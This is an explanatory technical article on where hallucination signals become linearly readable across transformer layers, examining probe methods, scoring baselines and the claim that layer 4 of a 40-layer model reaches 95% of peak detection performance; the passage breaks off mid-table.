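# Where hallucination signals become linearly readable in a transformer, and why early layers can carry most of them

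## What does it mean to read a hallucination signal from a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sometimes it hallucinates, meaning that it writes fluent text that is false or has no basis in the document the user supplied. Researchers can detect hallucinations by checking the text against a reference, or by sampling several answers and seeing whether they agree. They can also use the model's internal computations. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token it processes, and a small classifier can learn to predict from these numbers whether the text is hallucinated. Such classifiers often work well, sometimes at very early layers. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) reached 95% of their best score by layer 4 of a 40-layer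 model. How to interpret such a result depends on what the layers compute, and on how the experimenters defined hallucination and scored the classifier.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Suppose a user is chatting with one about bowling, and the prompt includes the background fact that three consecutive strikes make a "turkey". The model replies that four consecutive strikes make a turkey. The token to track is "four". CH-Wang and colleagues used this example in their instructions to annotators.

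The model starts from an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors for the tokens in the text are layer 0. In models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each vector typically has about 4,000 entries. Apart from any information about position, the vector for "four" is the same in every text, so it does not depend on the background sentence.

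Next comes attention. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query of "four" with the key of an earlier token gives a score for that token. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for position i is the weighted sum of the values:

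a_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here α_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j. If the weight on "three" in the background sentence is large, information about that word reaches "four". Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The sum never includes later tokens, because the model has to predict them, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

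A feed-forward block follows. It is a small two-step network that works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The block can recombine information already at "four", but only attention can bring in information from other tokens.

Both components add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer ℓ as

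h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and the result stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Models have from 12 to more than 96 layers, so researchers often compare them using relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 4 of 40, for example, has a relative depth of 0.1.

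After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state of "four" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, which here might be "consecutive". According to Jurafsky and Martin, the hidden state represents the current token in the earlier layers and usually the next token in the highest ones.

### Which errors count

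The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers applied it to any part of a summary that the article does not support. Later it came to cover false statements in general. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. For example, a model might be given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a summarisation researcher might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

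For probing, the most important distinction is between closed-book answering and grounded generation. In closed-book answering, the model has no source text and relies on what it learned in training. If it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the answer is wrong because Jon Fosse won. In grounded generation, the model writes from a source in the prompt, and any claim the source does not support is a hallucination, even if the claim is true.

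*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides ungrounded statements into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. CH-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a man named Deckard can now buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat in Los Angeles. A summary in which Deckard buys a goat in the country of Iran contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that calls the Nubian goat a British breed contains an extrinsic hallucination, even though the claim is correct.

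Papers use "extrinsic hallucination" in different ways. *HalluLens* (2025) measures it against the model's training data, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties the term to gaps in what a model has learned. Under both definitions, a wrong closed-book answer can be "extrinsic", which makes little sense under the older definition because there is no source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing scores across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions.

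The two settings also require the network to do different things. To flag Murakami, a layer needs access to a fact stored in the weights during training, whereas to flag "four" it only needs to compare two words in the input. CH-Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their work and closed-book studies. They note that a probe for factual truth can succeed only if the weights encode the truth, while a chatbot that works from a company's internal documents deals with material the weights may not contain. So there is no reason to expect the two signals to appear at the same depth.

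### Where the labelled examples come from

A classifier needs labeled examples of both correct and hallucinated answers. Many experiments use supplied answers, which come from a dataset. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) paired a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt, appended each to the prompt, and ran the model once over each resulting text. The dataset provides the labels, and the two classes are almost equal in size. But the model wrote none of these answers. It served as an observer model, so its hidden states can show only how it processes mistakes in text from another source.

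A judge has to decide whether text that the model generates is hallucinated. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, summarise news articles, continue conversations from a background sentence, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the shortest stretches of each response that would need changing to make it faithful. In the bowling reply, that stretch is the single word "four". A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it, and a response counted as hallucinated if it contained any such token. Hallucinations appeared in 28% of the summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions.

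Those labels are noisier than a dataset's. Annotators' agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.39 for the summaries to 0.55 for the restaurants. With this much disagreement, small differences between neighbouring layers are somewhat suspect.

### The linear probe and the layer sweep

The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe, a logistic regression on one hidden state h:

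p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability of hallucination. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels while the language model stays frozen.

Suppose a two-dimensional probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A token with hidden state (1.5, 0.5) gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe flags it. A token at (0.2, 1.0) gets −1.1, which gives about 0.25, so the probe doesn't flag it. The boundary between the two outcomes is the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, where p = 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane, but the probe still measures only how far a hidden state lies along one direction.

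The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The probes have their own parameters and send no training signal back, so they don't change the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier that, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running sum, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block and almost never rose from one block to the next.

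Researchers now call this procedure a layer sweep when they apply it to a language model. They train one probe per layer on the same examples, plot the scores against depth and call the best-scoring layer the peak layer. Aiersilan swept the embeddings and every block above them, using the hidden state of the last answer token. CH-Wang and colleagues placed two probes in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. Many researchers use a sweep only to find the peak layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which studies how knowledge passes from training data into a model's output, used one to pick the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data and then discarded the rest of the curve. The rest of the curve is more useful for studying where a signal emerges.

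### AUROC and F1

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated example higher than a random correct one. Suppose a probe gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.55 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six hallucinated-correct pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.55), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

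F1 requires a threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated examples that the detector flags). With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three answers, two of which are hallucinated, and misses one hallucinated answer. Precision, recall and F1 all equal 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises F1 to 0.86 without changing the probe or its AUROC.

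The F1 score a detector can reach by guessing also depends on the share q of hallucinated examples. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, so its F1 is 2q / (1 + q), or 0.70 for restaurant descriptions, where q = 0.54. CH-Wang and colleagues report a similar baseline, a biased coin with the bias tuned for the best F1, which scored 0.43 on summaries, 0.79 on dialogue and 0.71 on restaurant descriptions. They also trained a probe on human-written restaurant descriptions, some with errors they had created by altering the attributes, and tested it on descriptions generated by the model. It scored 0.71, no better than the coin, while a probe trained on the model's own descriptions scored 0.90.

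### An early truthfulness classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, were among the first to use hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentences from tables. For example, a true sentence gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, and the false version uses a number from another row, such as 34. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't score well by learning patterns specific to one topic.

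The classifier's accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B at layer 20 and 83% for Llama-2-7B at layer 16, where chance is 50%. Both models have 32 layers. The same type of classifier reached 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write 245 statements, which three people fact-checked. On these, layer 28 gave the best accuracy, 71%, after they tuned the threshold on part of the data. They could not explain why the best layer was no longer layer 20.

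These experiments did not test early layers. Azaria and Mitchell tried only layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, because they expected layers near the input to extract lower-level information. Layer 16 worked best for Llama-2, so an earlier layer may work even better. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reused the classifier and also started at layer 16 in all but its smallest model.

The classifier was also not a linear probe. It had three hidden layers, so it could carry out some of the computation that separates true from false, and its success does not establish that a linear probe would have done as well. More recent evidence suggests that the extra layers add little. Aiersilan trained linear and multilayer probes on three models and four datasets of supplied answers, and their best AUROCs never differed by more than about 0.01.

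### Present and readable

It is tempting to think of a layer sweep as a record of when the model acquires information about an error. That cannot be right for the network as a whole. A forward pass is a deterministic function of its input. Write X for the input text, H_ℓ for the hidden states of all tokens at layer ℓ, and Y for the label. Each H_ℓ is computable from the one before, and a result called the data processing inequality then guarantees that

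I(Y; H_ℓ) ≤ I(Y; H_(ℓ−1)) ≤ … ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Depth can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Random sampling during generation makes no difference, since each word becomes part of the input once the model has chosen it.

A model's stored knowledge is part of the function its layers compute, because the weights are the same for every input. If the weights store the fact that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the network can use it to turn a question and a wrong answer into a signal that the answer is false. Anyone who knew the same fact could have worked that out from the text.

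Probes nevertheless improve with depth. Alain and Bengio explained the same apparent contradiction in image classifiers by comparing a picture of a lion with its hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. Readability can rise even without training the network. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, random layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

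The bowling example shows what a layer can contribute. Let h₁ be +1 if the source gives three strikes and −1 if it gives four, and define h₂ the same way for the reply. Suppose all four combinations are equally common.

| Source | Reply | h₁ | h₂ | Label | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | three | +1 | +1 | faithful | 0 |
| three | four | +1 | −1 | hallucinated | 2 |
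| four | three | −1 | +1 | hallucinated | 2 |
| four | four | −1 | −1 | faithful | 0 |

The pair (h₁, h₂) determines the label completely, but the hallucinated cases sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the faithful ones. Every linear probe on these two numbers has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A single feed-forward block can compute the quantity in the last column and add it to the residual stream, where a linear probe then has an AUROC of 1.0. The block makes the label linearly readable without adding any information about it.

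The table also assumes that both numbers are already at the same token. At layer 0, the hidden state of the reply's "four" contains h₂, but h₁ is several words back, in the source. The inequality holds for all hidden states taken together, but a single token's hidden state can gain information at any layer where attention brings some in from other tokens. Most probes read one token at a time, so a rising curve in a layer sweep can reflect either this transfer between tokens or the change of form.

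If a probe does well at layer 4, the signal took little computation to expose, only four rounds of attention, each followed by a feed-forward block. That might be enough to compare two number words. It might also be enough to detect some feature of the wording that happens to be more common in hallucinated text, and the probe's score would look the same in both cases.

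## What lies behind the finding that layer 4 reaches 95% of peak performance?

To get the layer-4 figure, CH-Wang and colleagues trained 80 probes per task, two for each of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B. They plotted the scores against depth and marked where each curve first passed 95% of its own peak. The abstract's wording is "as early as layer 4", so layer 4 is the earliest of these crossings, and other curves may have crossed later. To interpret the figure, one needs to know what the probes had access to and how well guessing would have scored on the same measure.

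### The three tasks

For the news task, CH-Wang and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of CNN and Daily Mail articles and kept the first three sentences that Llama-2 wrote. The dialogue prompts contained two worked examples, and the restaurant prompts contained several. The model sampled each token from the two most probable options, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers used a pilot to choose the number of worked examples so that the model would produce a mix of faithful and hallucinated text. The share of hallucinated responses in each task therefore depends partly on the setup.

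This gave 4,684 summaries, 924 dialogue replies and 4,998 restaurant descriptions. The full dataset has more than 15,000 annotated texts because it also includes human-written responses with deliberate errors. For dialogue and restaurants, the researchers created these errors by editing the source, not the response. For example, if they removed the attribute "pub" from the list, a description that mentioned a pub was no longer faithful. Probes trained and tested on such texts reached F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.99. The layer curves come from text that Llama-2 generated itself.

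Each probe was trained on 70% of a task's examples, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. The test sets contain about 940 summaries and 1,000 restaurant descriptions, but only about 185 dialogue replies.

### A probe that reads the whole response

The curves do not come from the single-token linear probe described earlier. They come from attention-pooling probes, which combine the vectors of all the response's tokens before classifying. For a response with n tokens, the probe computes

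h̄ = Σ α_j h_j, with α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

p = sigmoid(w·h̄)

Training adjusts both w and q, and q determines which tokens count most. Suppose a reply has three tokens, "four", "consecutive" and "strikes", and their dot products with q are 2, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average consists mostly of the vector for "four".

Pooling makes it easier for a probe to succeed at early layers. A linear probe on the last token can use the word "four" only if attention has already moved information about it to that token, whereas a pooling probe can read it directly at the word's own position, at any layer. And because q picks out different tokens in different responses, the pooling probe as a whole is not a linear function of the hidden states. The layer-4 result therefore doesn't establish that a linear probe on one token would do equally well there.

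CH-Wang and colleagues compared linear and pooling probes on a different task, marking the hallucinated spans within a response. On a span-level F1 that gives partial credit for overlap, the best single-layer linear probes scored 0.52 on summaries, 0.77 on dialogue and 0.54 on restaurants, and the best pooling probes scored 0.54, 0.79 and 0.54. So pooling adds little at the best layer, at least on this task. It may matter more at early layers, where the model has had less chance to move information between tokens, but the paper has no layer curve for the linear probes.

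The probes also seem to differ from a standard layer sweep by reading what each component adds to the residual stream instead of the running sum. The plots are labeled "mlp" and "self_attn.o_proj", the names of modules whose output the model adds to the stream. Information that layer 3 adds need not appear in layer 25's own contribution. A falling curve would then mean that later components add less information about the error, even if the stream still contains it.

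### Scores at the best layer

The table gives F1 scores for detecting whether a response contains any hallucination. CH-Wang and colleagues used the validation set to choose the layer for the single-layer probes.

| Detector | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, tuned for F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Probability Llama-2 gave its own response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
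| ChatGPT, asked whether the response is consistent | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best single-layer pooling probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Probes from all layers combined | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The expert was a professional annotator who had not worked on the reference labels but could study the training annotations and did a practice round. The low score on summaries is understandable, since checking a summary means going through a long article, and the original annotators also agreed least on this task. The probes had an advantage over the expert because they trained on thousands of labels from the original annotators and could pick up their habits.

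These are results within one task; the probes transferred poorly to the other tasks.

### How the score changes with depth

Performance rose gradually from the first layer to a peak somewhere between layers 10 and 20. CH-Wang and colleagues describe the signal as reliably present from layer 5 onward, with small local peaks between layers 5 and 10. Scores generally declined after the main peak, but for news summaries they rose again from layer 30 and were highest at layer 40, the last layer. So "95% of peak" compares an early layer with the last layer for summaries, and with a middle layer for the other two tasks.

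Feed-forward outputs scored slightly better than attention outputs and peaked slightly deeper. This fits the order of operations within a layer, where attention comes first.

At every depth, extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source doesn't mention, were easier to detect than intrinsic ones, which contradict it. Both were easiest to detect between layers 10 and 20. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that an extrinsic hallucination reflects a failure to find the desired information in the source, and an intrinsic one a misunderstanding of it. Part of the gap could come from the metric, because extrinsic hallucinations were 1.8 times as common and F1 tends to be higher for more common classes. Flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.18 for a type that occurs in 10% of responses and 0.31 for one that occurs in 18%. But extrinsic hallucinations also had higher recall in another version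 of the paper, and recall doesn't rise merely because a type is common.

The researchers ran the 13B model's responses through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, trained probes on those models' hidden states, and found no significant difference in scores by model size. The 7B and 70B models were processing another model's responses, so whatever the probes detected was recoverable from a network that had not made the error. The published layer curves cover only the 13B model, so this experiment does not show whether a 70B model, with 80 layers, would also reach 95% of peak performance by layer 4 or by a tenth of its depth.

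A logistic regression on the outputs of all 80 probes raised F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02 over the best single layer, and the gain was not statistically significant. If early and middle layers had caught different hallucinations, combining them should have done clearly better than either. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that probes at different layers detect different types or correlates of hallucination. This result only weakly supports the idea that the signal at layer 4 is an earlier and weaker version of the one at layer 15, because combining probes that detect different cues would also add little if those cues tended to occur in the same responses.

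### How much is 95% of the peak?

A percentage of peak performance is measured from zero, but even a tuned coin flip scores well above zero. On dialogue, the coin flip scored 0.79 and the best single layer 0.93, so the coin flip reached 85% of the peak. It reached 80% on restaurants and 59% on summaries. A layer at 95% of the peak on dialogue therefore has about two-thirds of the best layer's gain over the coin flip.

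The above-baseline share measures this directly:

share = (score at the layer − baseline) / (peak − baseline)

A layer's gain over guessing, as a share of the peak layer's gain, is 0 for a layer that does no better than guessing and 1 for the peak layer. For dialogue, guessing scores 0.79 and the peak layer scores 0.93, a gain of 0.14. A layer at 95% of the peak scores 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835. Its gain is 0.8835 − 0.79 = 0.0935, which is about 67% of the peak layer's gain.

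| Task | Coin | Peak | 95% of peak | Gain at 95% of peak | Gain at peak | Above-baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.6935 | 0.2635 | 0.30 | 88% |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.8835 | 0.0935 | 0.14 | 67% |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.8455 | 0.1355 | 0.18 | 75% |

The shares are this reference's own calculation from the paper's rounded scores. The true dialogue scores could differ from the printed ones by up to 0.005, so the dialogue share could be anywhere from 64% to 69%. The shares also describe a layer at exactly 95% of peak performance. A layer that has just crossed that level is slightly above it, and layer 4 is below it for any task whose curve crossed later.

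So the early layers carry most of the detectable signal, but the 95% figure understates how much is missing. On dialogue, a layer at 95% of peak F1 (0.884) still lacks about a third of the best layer's improvement over guessing. Reaching 95% of that improvement would require an F1 of 0.923.

The gap between the two percentages depends on how far the peak stands above the baseline. For any layer at 95% of the peak,

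share = 1 − 0.05 × peak / (peak − baseline)

The other version of the paper reports lower scores. Its best single layer reaches 0.43, 0.86 and 0.86, compared with 0.38, 0.78 and 0.72 for the coin. With these scores, the formula gives a layer at 95% of the peak only 57%, 46% and 69% of the gain over the coin, where 46% is the share on dialogue.

For AUROC the baseline is always 0.5. If the peak is 0.90, a layer at 95% of the peak scores 0.855, and its share of the gain over that baseline is (0.855 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.355 / 0.40, or about 89%. The two percentages differ more when the detector is weak. If the peak is 0.60, a layer at 95% of the peak has only 70% of the gain.

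*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) corrects for guessing in the same way. It compares a full probe with one that uses a single number, the position of a hidden state along the line between the average correct and the average hallucinated example. Across three models and three datasets of supplied answers, the single-number probe reached an AUROC of 0.834 and the full probe 0.928. A plain ratio would give 90%, but the paper reports the share of above-chance performance, 0.334 / 0.428, which is 78%. This share depends on how strong the best competing probe is, and it falls to 74% against a better-regularised full probe that scored 0.952.

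### Which baseline?

A coin flip is a very easy baseline to beat because it ignores the response. A stricter baseline would take little compute and already predict hallucination. One candidate in the paper's table is the probability Llama-2 assigned to its own response, which scores 0.64 on summaries. Measured from that score, a layer at 95% of the peak achieves (0.6935 − 0.64) / (0.73 − 0.64), or 59% of the gain, compared with 88% when measured from the coin flip. On restaurants the figure barely changes, from 75% to 74%, because the model's confidence there is hardly more informative than guessing.

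*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) turns this into a general method with two reference points. The floor is the score achievable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. Garg divides the probe's gain over the floor by the distance between floor and ceiling. The above-baseline share instead uses an uninformed baseline as its floor and the best layer's score as its ceiling, which may fall well short of what the text allows. A share of 90% at layer 4 therefore means that layer 4 comes close to the best probe found, even if that probe misses many hallucinations.

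Garg's reanalysis of published truth probes shows how much the floor can change. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that saw only fragments of the wording reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe could add almost nothing. The same kind of classifier, trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.49, no better than chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on that transfer, which is 94% of the way from the 0.49 floor to perfect accuracy.

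The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion about where information is. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover spelling properties, such as a word's last letter, from the hidden states of 16 models. One comparison measured how much of this information remained readable at the end of a prompt that didn't ask about spelling. Some signal seemed to remain when the baseline always gave the most common answer, but the signal for the last letter was −0.01, or nothing, when the baseline was a predictor given simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

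### Why the peak is uncertain

The above-baseline share has the peak in its denominator, and the peak is the largest of many measurements. Each measurement depends partly on chance, through the choice of test examples. The peak tends to come from a good layer that the test examples happened to favor, so it overstates how good that layer is.

An idealised case gives a sense of the effect's size. Suppose 40 layers are equally good, and each measured F1 deviates from the true value by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.015, roughly what one would expect for the 185 dialogue replies. The highest of 40 such errors is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above zero, so the peak would appear 0.032 too high. The effect is smaller in real layers because their errors are correlated, as they make many of the same mistakes on the same test examples. Acharya and colleagues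 measured the effect for 12 layers and 800 examples per task. The highest accuracy over layers was between 0.001 and 0.019 above the accuracy they got by choosing the layer on separate data.

An error of 0.02 matters when the total gain is 0.14. Suppose layer 4 scores 0.88 on dialogue. With a peak of 0.93, its share of the gain is 0.09 / 0.14, or 64%. If the peak's true value is 0.91, the share is 0.09 / 0.12, or 75%. An inflated peak therefore makes the early layers' share look smaller than it is.

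Noise can also have the opposite effect. CH-Wang and colleagues marked the first layer to exceed the threshold, and a rising curve with random bumps will often cross a threshold early, on an upward bump. On dialogue, 95% of the peak is about 0.047 F1 below the peak, which in a test set of this size corresponds to roughly a dozen replies classified differently. The difference between layer 4 and, say, layer 7 may therefore not mean much.

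Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another avoids an inflated peak. CH-Wang and colleagues did this for the scores in their table, so those scores are a safer basis for the calculation above than the tops of the plotted curves. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of 444 programming problems, each time choosing a layer by cross-validation within the training part and scoring it on the rest. The task was to predict from the last prompt token whether the code that a 36-layer model was about to write would pass its tests.

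| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every layer was chosen as best at least twice. In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUROCs of all eight layers lay between 0.873 and 0.878, a range smaller than the uncertainty of ±0.008 on the final estimate of 0.881. These results don't reliably identify a best layer, although all eight clearly contain the signal. Layer 29, the lowest layer Di Cicco tested, was chosen 13 times, so the plateau could well begin earlier.

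Plateaus like this are common. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on questions about popular misconceptions, layer 18 scored highest at 0.943, but layers 17 to 21 all exceeded 0.93. Each of the five has an above-baseline share of at least 97%. Scores close to the maximum create the same problem. Aiersilan's probes reached at least 0.997 on one dataset for all three models, so differences in the third decimal place determine the peak.

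*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests more directly whether layer selection matters. Its detector looks for the token at which a hallucination begins, using the hidden states of a small observer model at a few supposedly critical layers. A follow-up experiment replaced these with five attention and five feed-forward layers picked at random. With the random layers, precision, recall and F1 were as good or better for every version of the detector. The experiment used only one random set, so it cannot show that any set would work as well, but the careful selection evidently brought no benefit over this one.

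For these reasons, a single peak layer is a poor summary of a sweep. The best layer can vary for no meaningful reason. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports one model that peaked at the embeddings and warns that this may be an extraction error. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy. A steep rise over the first few layers followed by a long, nearly flat stretch holds up under small changes to the test set, and the results for restaurants and dialogue have this shape. The peak can be misleading for summaries, where it falls at layer 40 although most of the signal is available far earlier.

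### What does a layer add to the words themselves?

CH-Wang and colleagues began their sweep after the first attention component and did not train a probe on layer 0, the token embeddings. Their curves therefore show how much of the signal is readable by layer 4, but not how much was already readable in the embeddings. That share can be large. In Acharya and colleagues' spelling experiments, the embeddings accounted for 73% of the readable signal about a word's last letter and 82% of the signal about its most frequent letter, after subtracting what simple facts about the word predict. An early layer would have scored well on either property just by preserving the information in the embeddings.

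The obvious correction is to train a probe on the embeddings as well and subtract its score:

score(layer ℓ) − score(layer 0)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why subtracting the embedding probe's accuracy from a later layer's can mislead. Suppose a probe on the embeddings classifies 80% of responses correctly because certain words are common in hallucinations. A probe on layer 4 also gets 80%, but it does so by detecting contradictions with the source and can no longer pick up the words. The difference is zero, which suggests that the four layers added nothing, even though a probe on the embeddings and layer 4 together might reach 95%.

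Conditional probing measures that improvement. It trains one probe on the baseline and the layer joined end to end, and another on the baseline joined to a block of zeros, and takes the difference:

score([layer 0; layer ℓ]) − score([layer 0; zeros])

In the example, this difference is 95% − 80%, or 15 percentage points. It measures only what the layer adds to the embeddings, so it doesn't fall when the layer fails to preserve information the embeddings already contained. The zeros keep the number of inputs the same for both probes.

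Hewitt and colleagues connect the method to a form of information that depends on the reader. Unlike ordinary mutual information, which cannot increase with depth, their measure restricts the reader to a set V of allowed functions, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing R is

H_V(Y | R) = the smallest average of −log f(Y | R) that any f in V can achieve

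and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R). In the bowling table, where no straight line separated faithful from hallucinated replies, a linear reader can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to every case. The uncertainty stays at one bit and the usable information is zero. After the feed-forward block has computed the extra quantity, a linear reader can come as close to certainty as it likes, and the usable information rises to one bit. Under this definition a layer really can create information, by making it readable.

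Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on two older language models and on linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Many English words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so the embeddings alone predict most of the labels. In ELMo, which has two layers above its embeddings, the ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from the second layer retaining less information about the word itself. In the 12-layer transformer RoBERTa, only the part-of-speech information already available in the embeddings faded in the later layers. Information derived from context persisted much deeper. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditioning on the embeddings made no difference to the curves.

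If early layers add a lot to the embeddings, a few rounds of attention have already computed something useful, for example by comparing a reply with its source. If they add little, the high score at layer 4 comes from the response's choice of words. The decline after layer 20 in CH-Wang and colleagues' curves might likewise be a loss of word-level cues, while the contextual part of the signal stays intact. Distinguishing these cases would require the layer-0 probe, which is missing from their published results.

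Applying the method to their setup would take some care. Unlike an embedding, a hidden state at layer 4 can already include information about neighbouring words, so a conditional gain there could come from a suspicious phrase as easily as from a comparison with the source. A pooling probe on all the response's embeddings would be a stricter baseline, though it would still miss word order. The datasets are also small. In Llama-2-13B each vector has 5,120 entries, so the combined probe would have 10,240 inputs and only about 650 dialogue replies to train on. With so few examples, a useful layer can appear to add nothing because the probe overfits.

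Conditional gains are also hard to compare between datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the data became noisier, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that any reader could have gained from the data also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model captured 95% of the available gain both times, so the drop was not a sign that its representation had deteriorated. Likewise, a layer may work equally well on news summaries and restaurant descriptions but add less on the summaries because their source makes errors harder to find.

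## At which depth do later studies find the signal?

CH-Wang and colleagues' result comes from one 40-layer model that wrote from a source. Most later layer sweeps, run on newer models and other tasks, peak in the middle of the network or somewhat later. How much of the signal early layers carry is harder to establish, because most papers show that part of the curve only as a plot. Two studies from 2026 report early-layer scores as numbers. In chain-of-thought reasoning, layer 2 reaches at least 85% of the peak layer's gain over chance. On multiple-choice questions, the first layer reaches between 7% and 66% of that gain, depending on the model.

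### Chain-of-thought reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and any step can introduce an error. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to find the faulty steps. They collected more than 10,000 reasoning chains from three models and treated each sentence as one step. Claude 4.5 labelled the steps, given a verdict on whether the final answer was right. Human experts reviewed 5% of the data and agreed with more than 96% of those labels.

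The probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states in one sentence. In a sentence of L tokens, the weight of token n is proportional to

exp((n − 1) / (L − 1))

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Lu and colleagues trained a probe on every second layer. The table gives AUROCs, with the above-baseline share in brackets (the baseline is 0.5).

| Model | Layers | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Peak |
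|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.827 (86%) | 0.843 (90%) | 0.862 (95%) | 0.880 at layer 16 |
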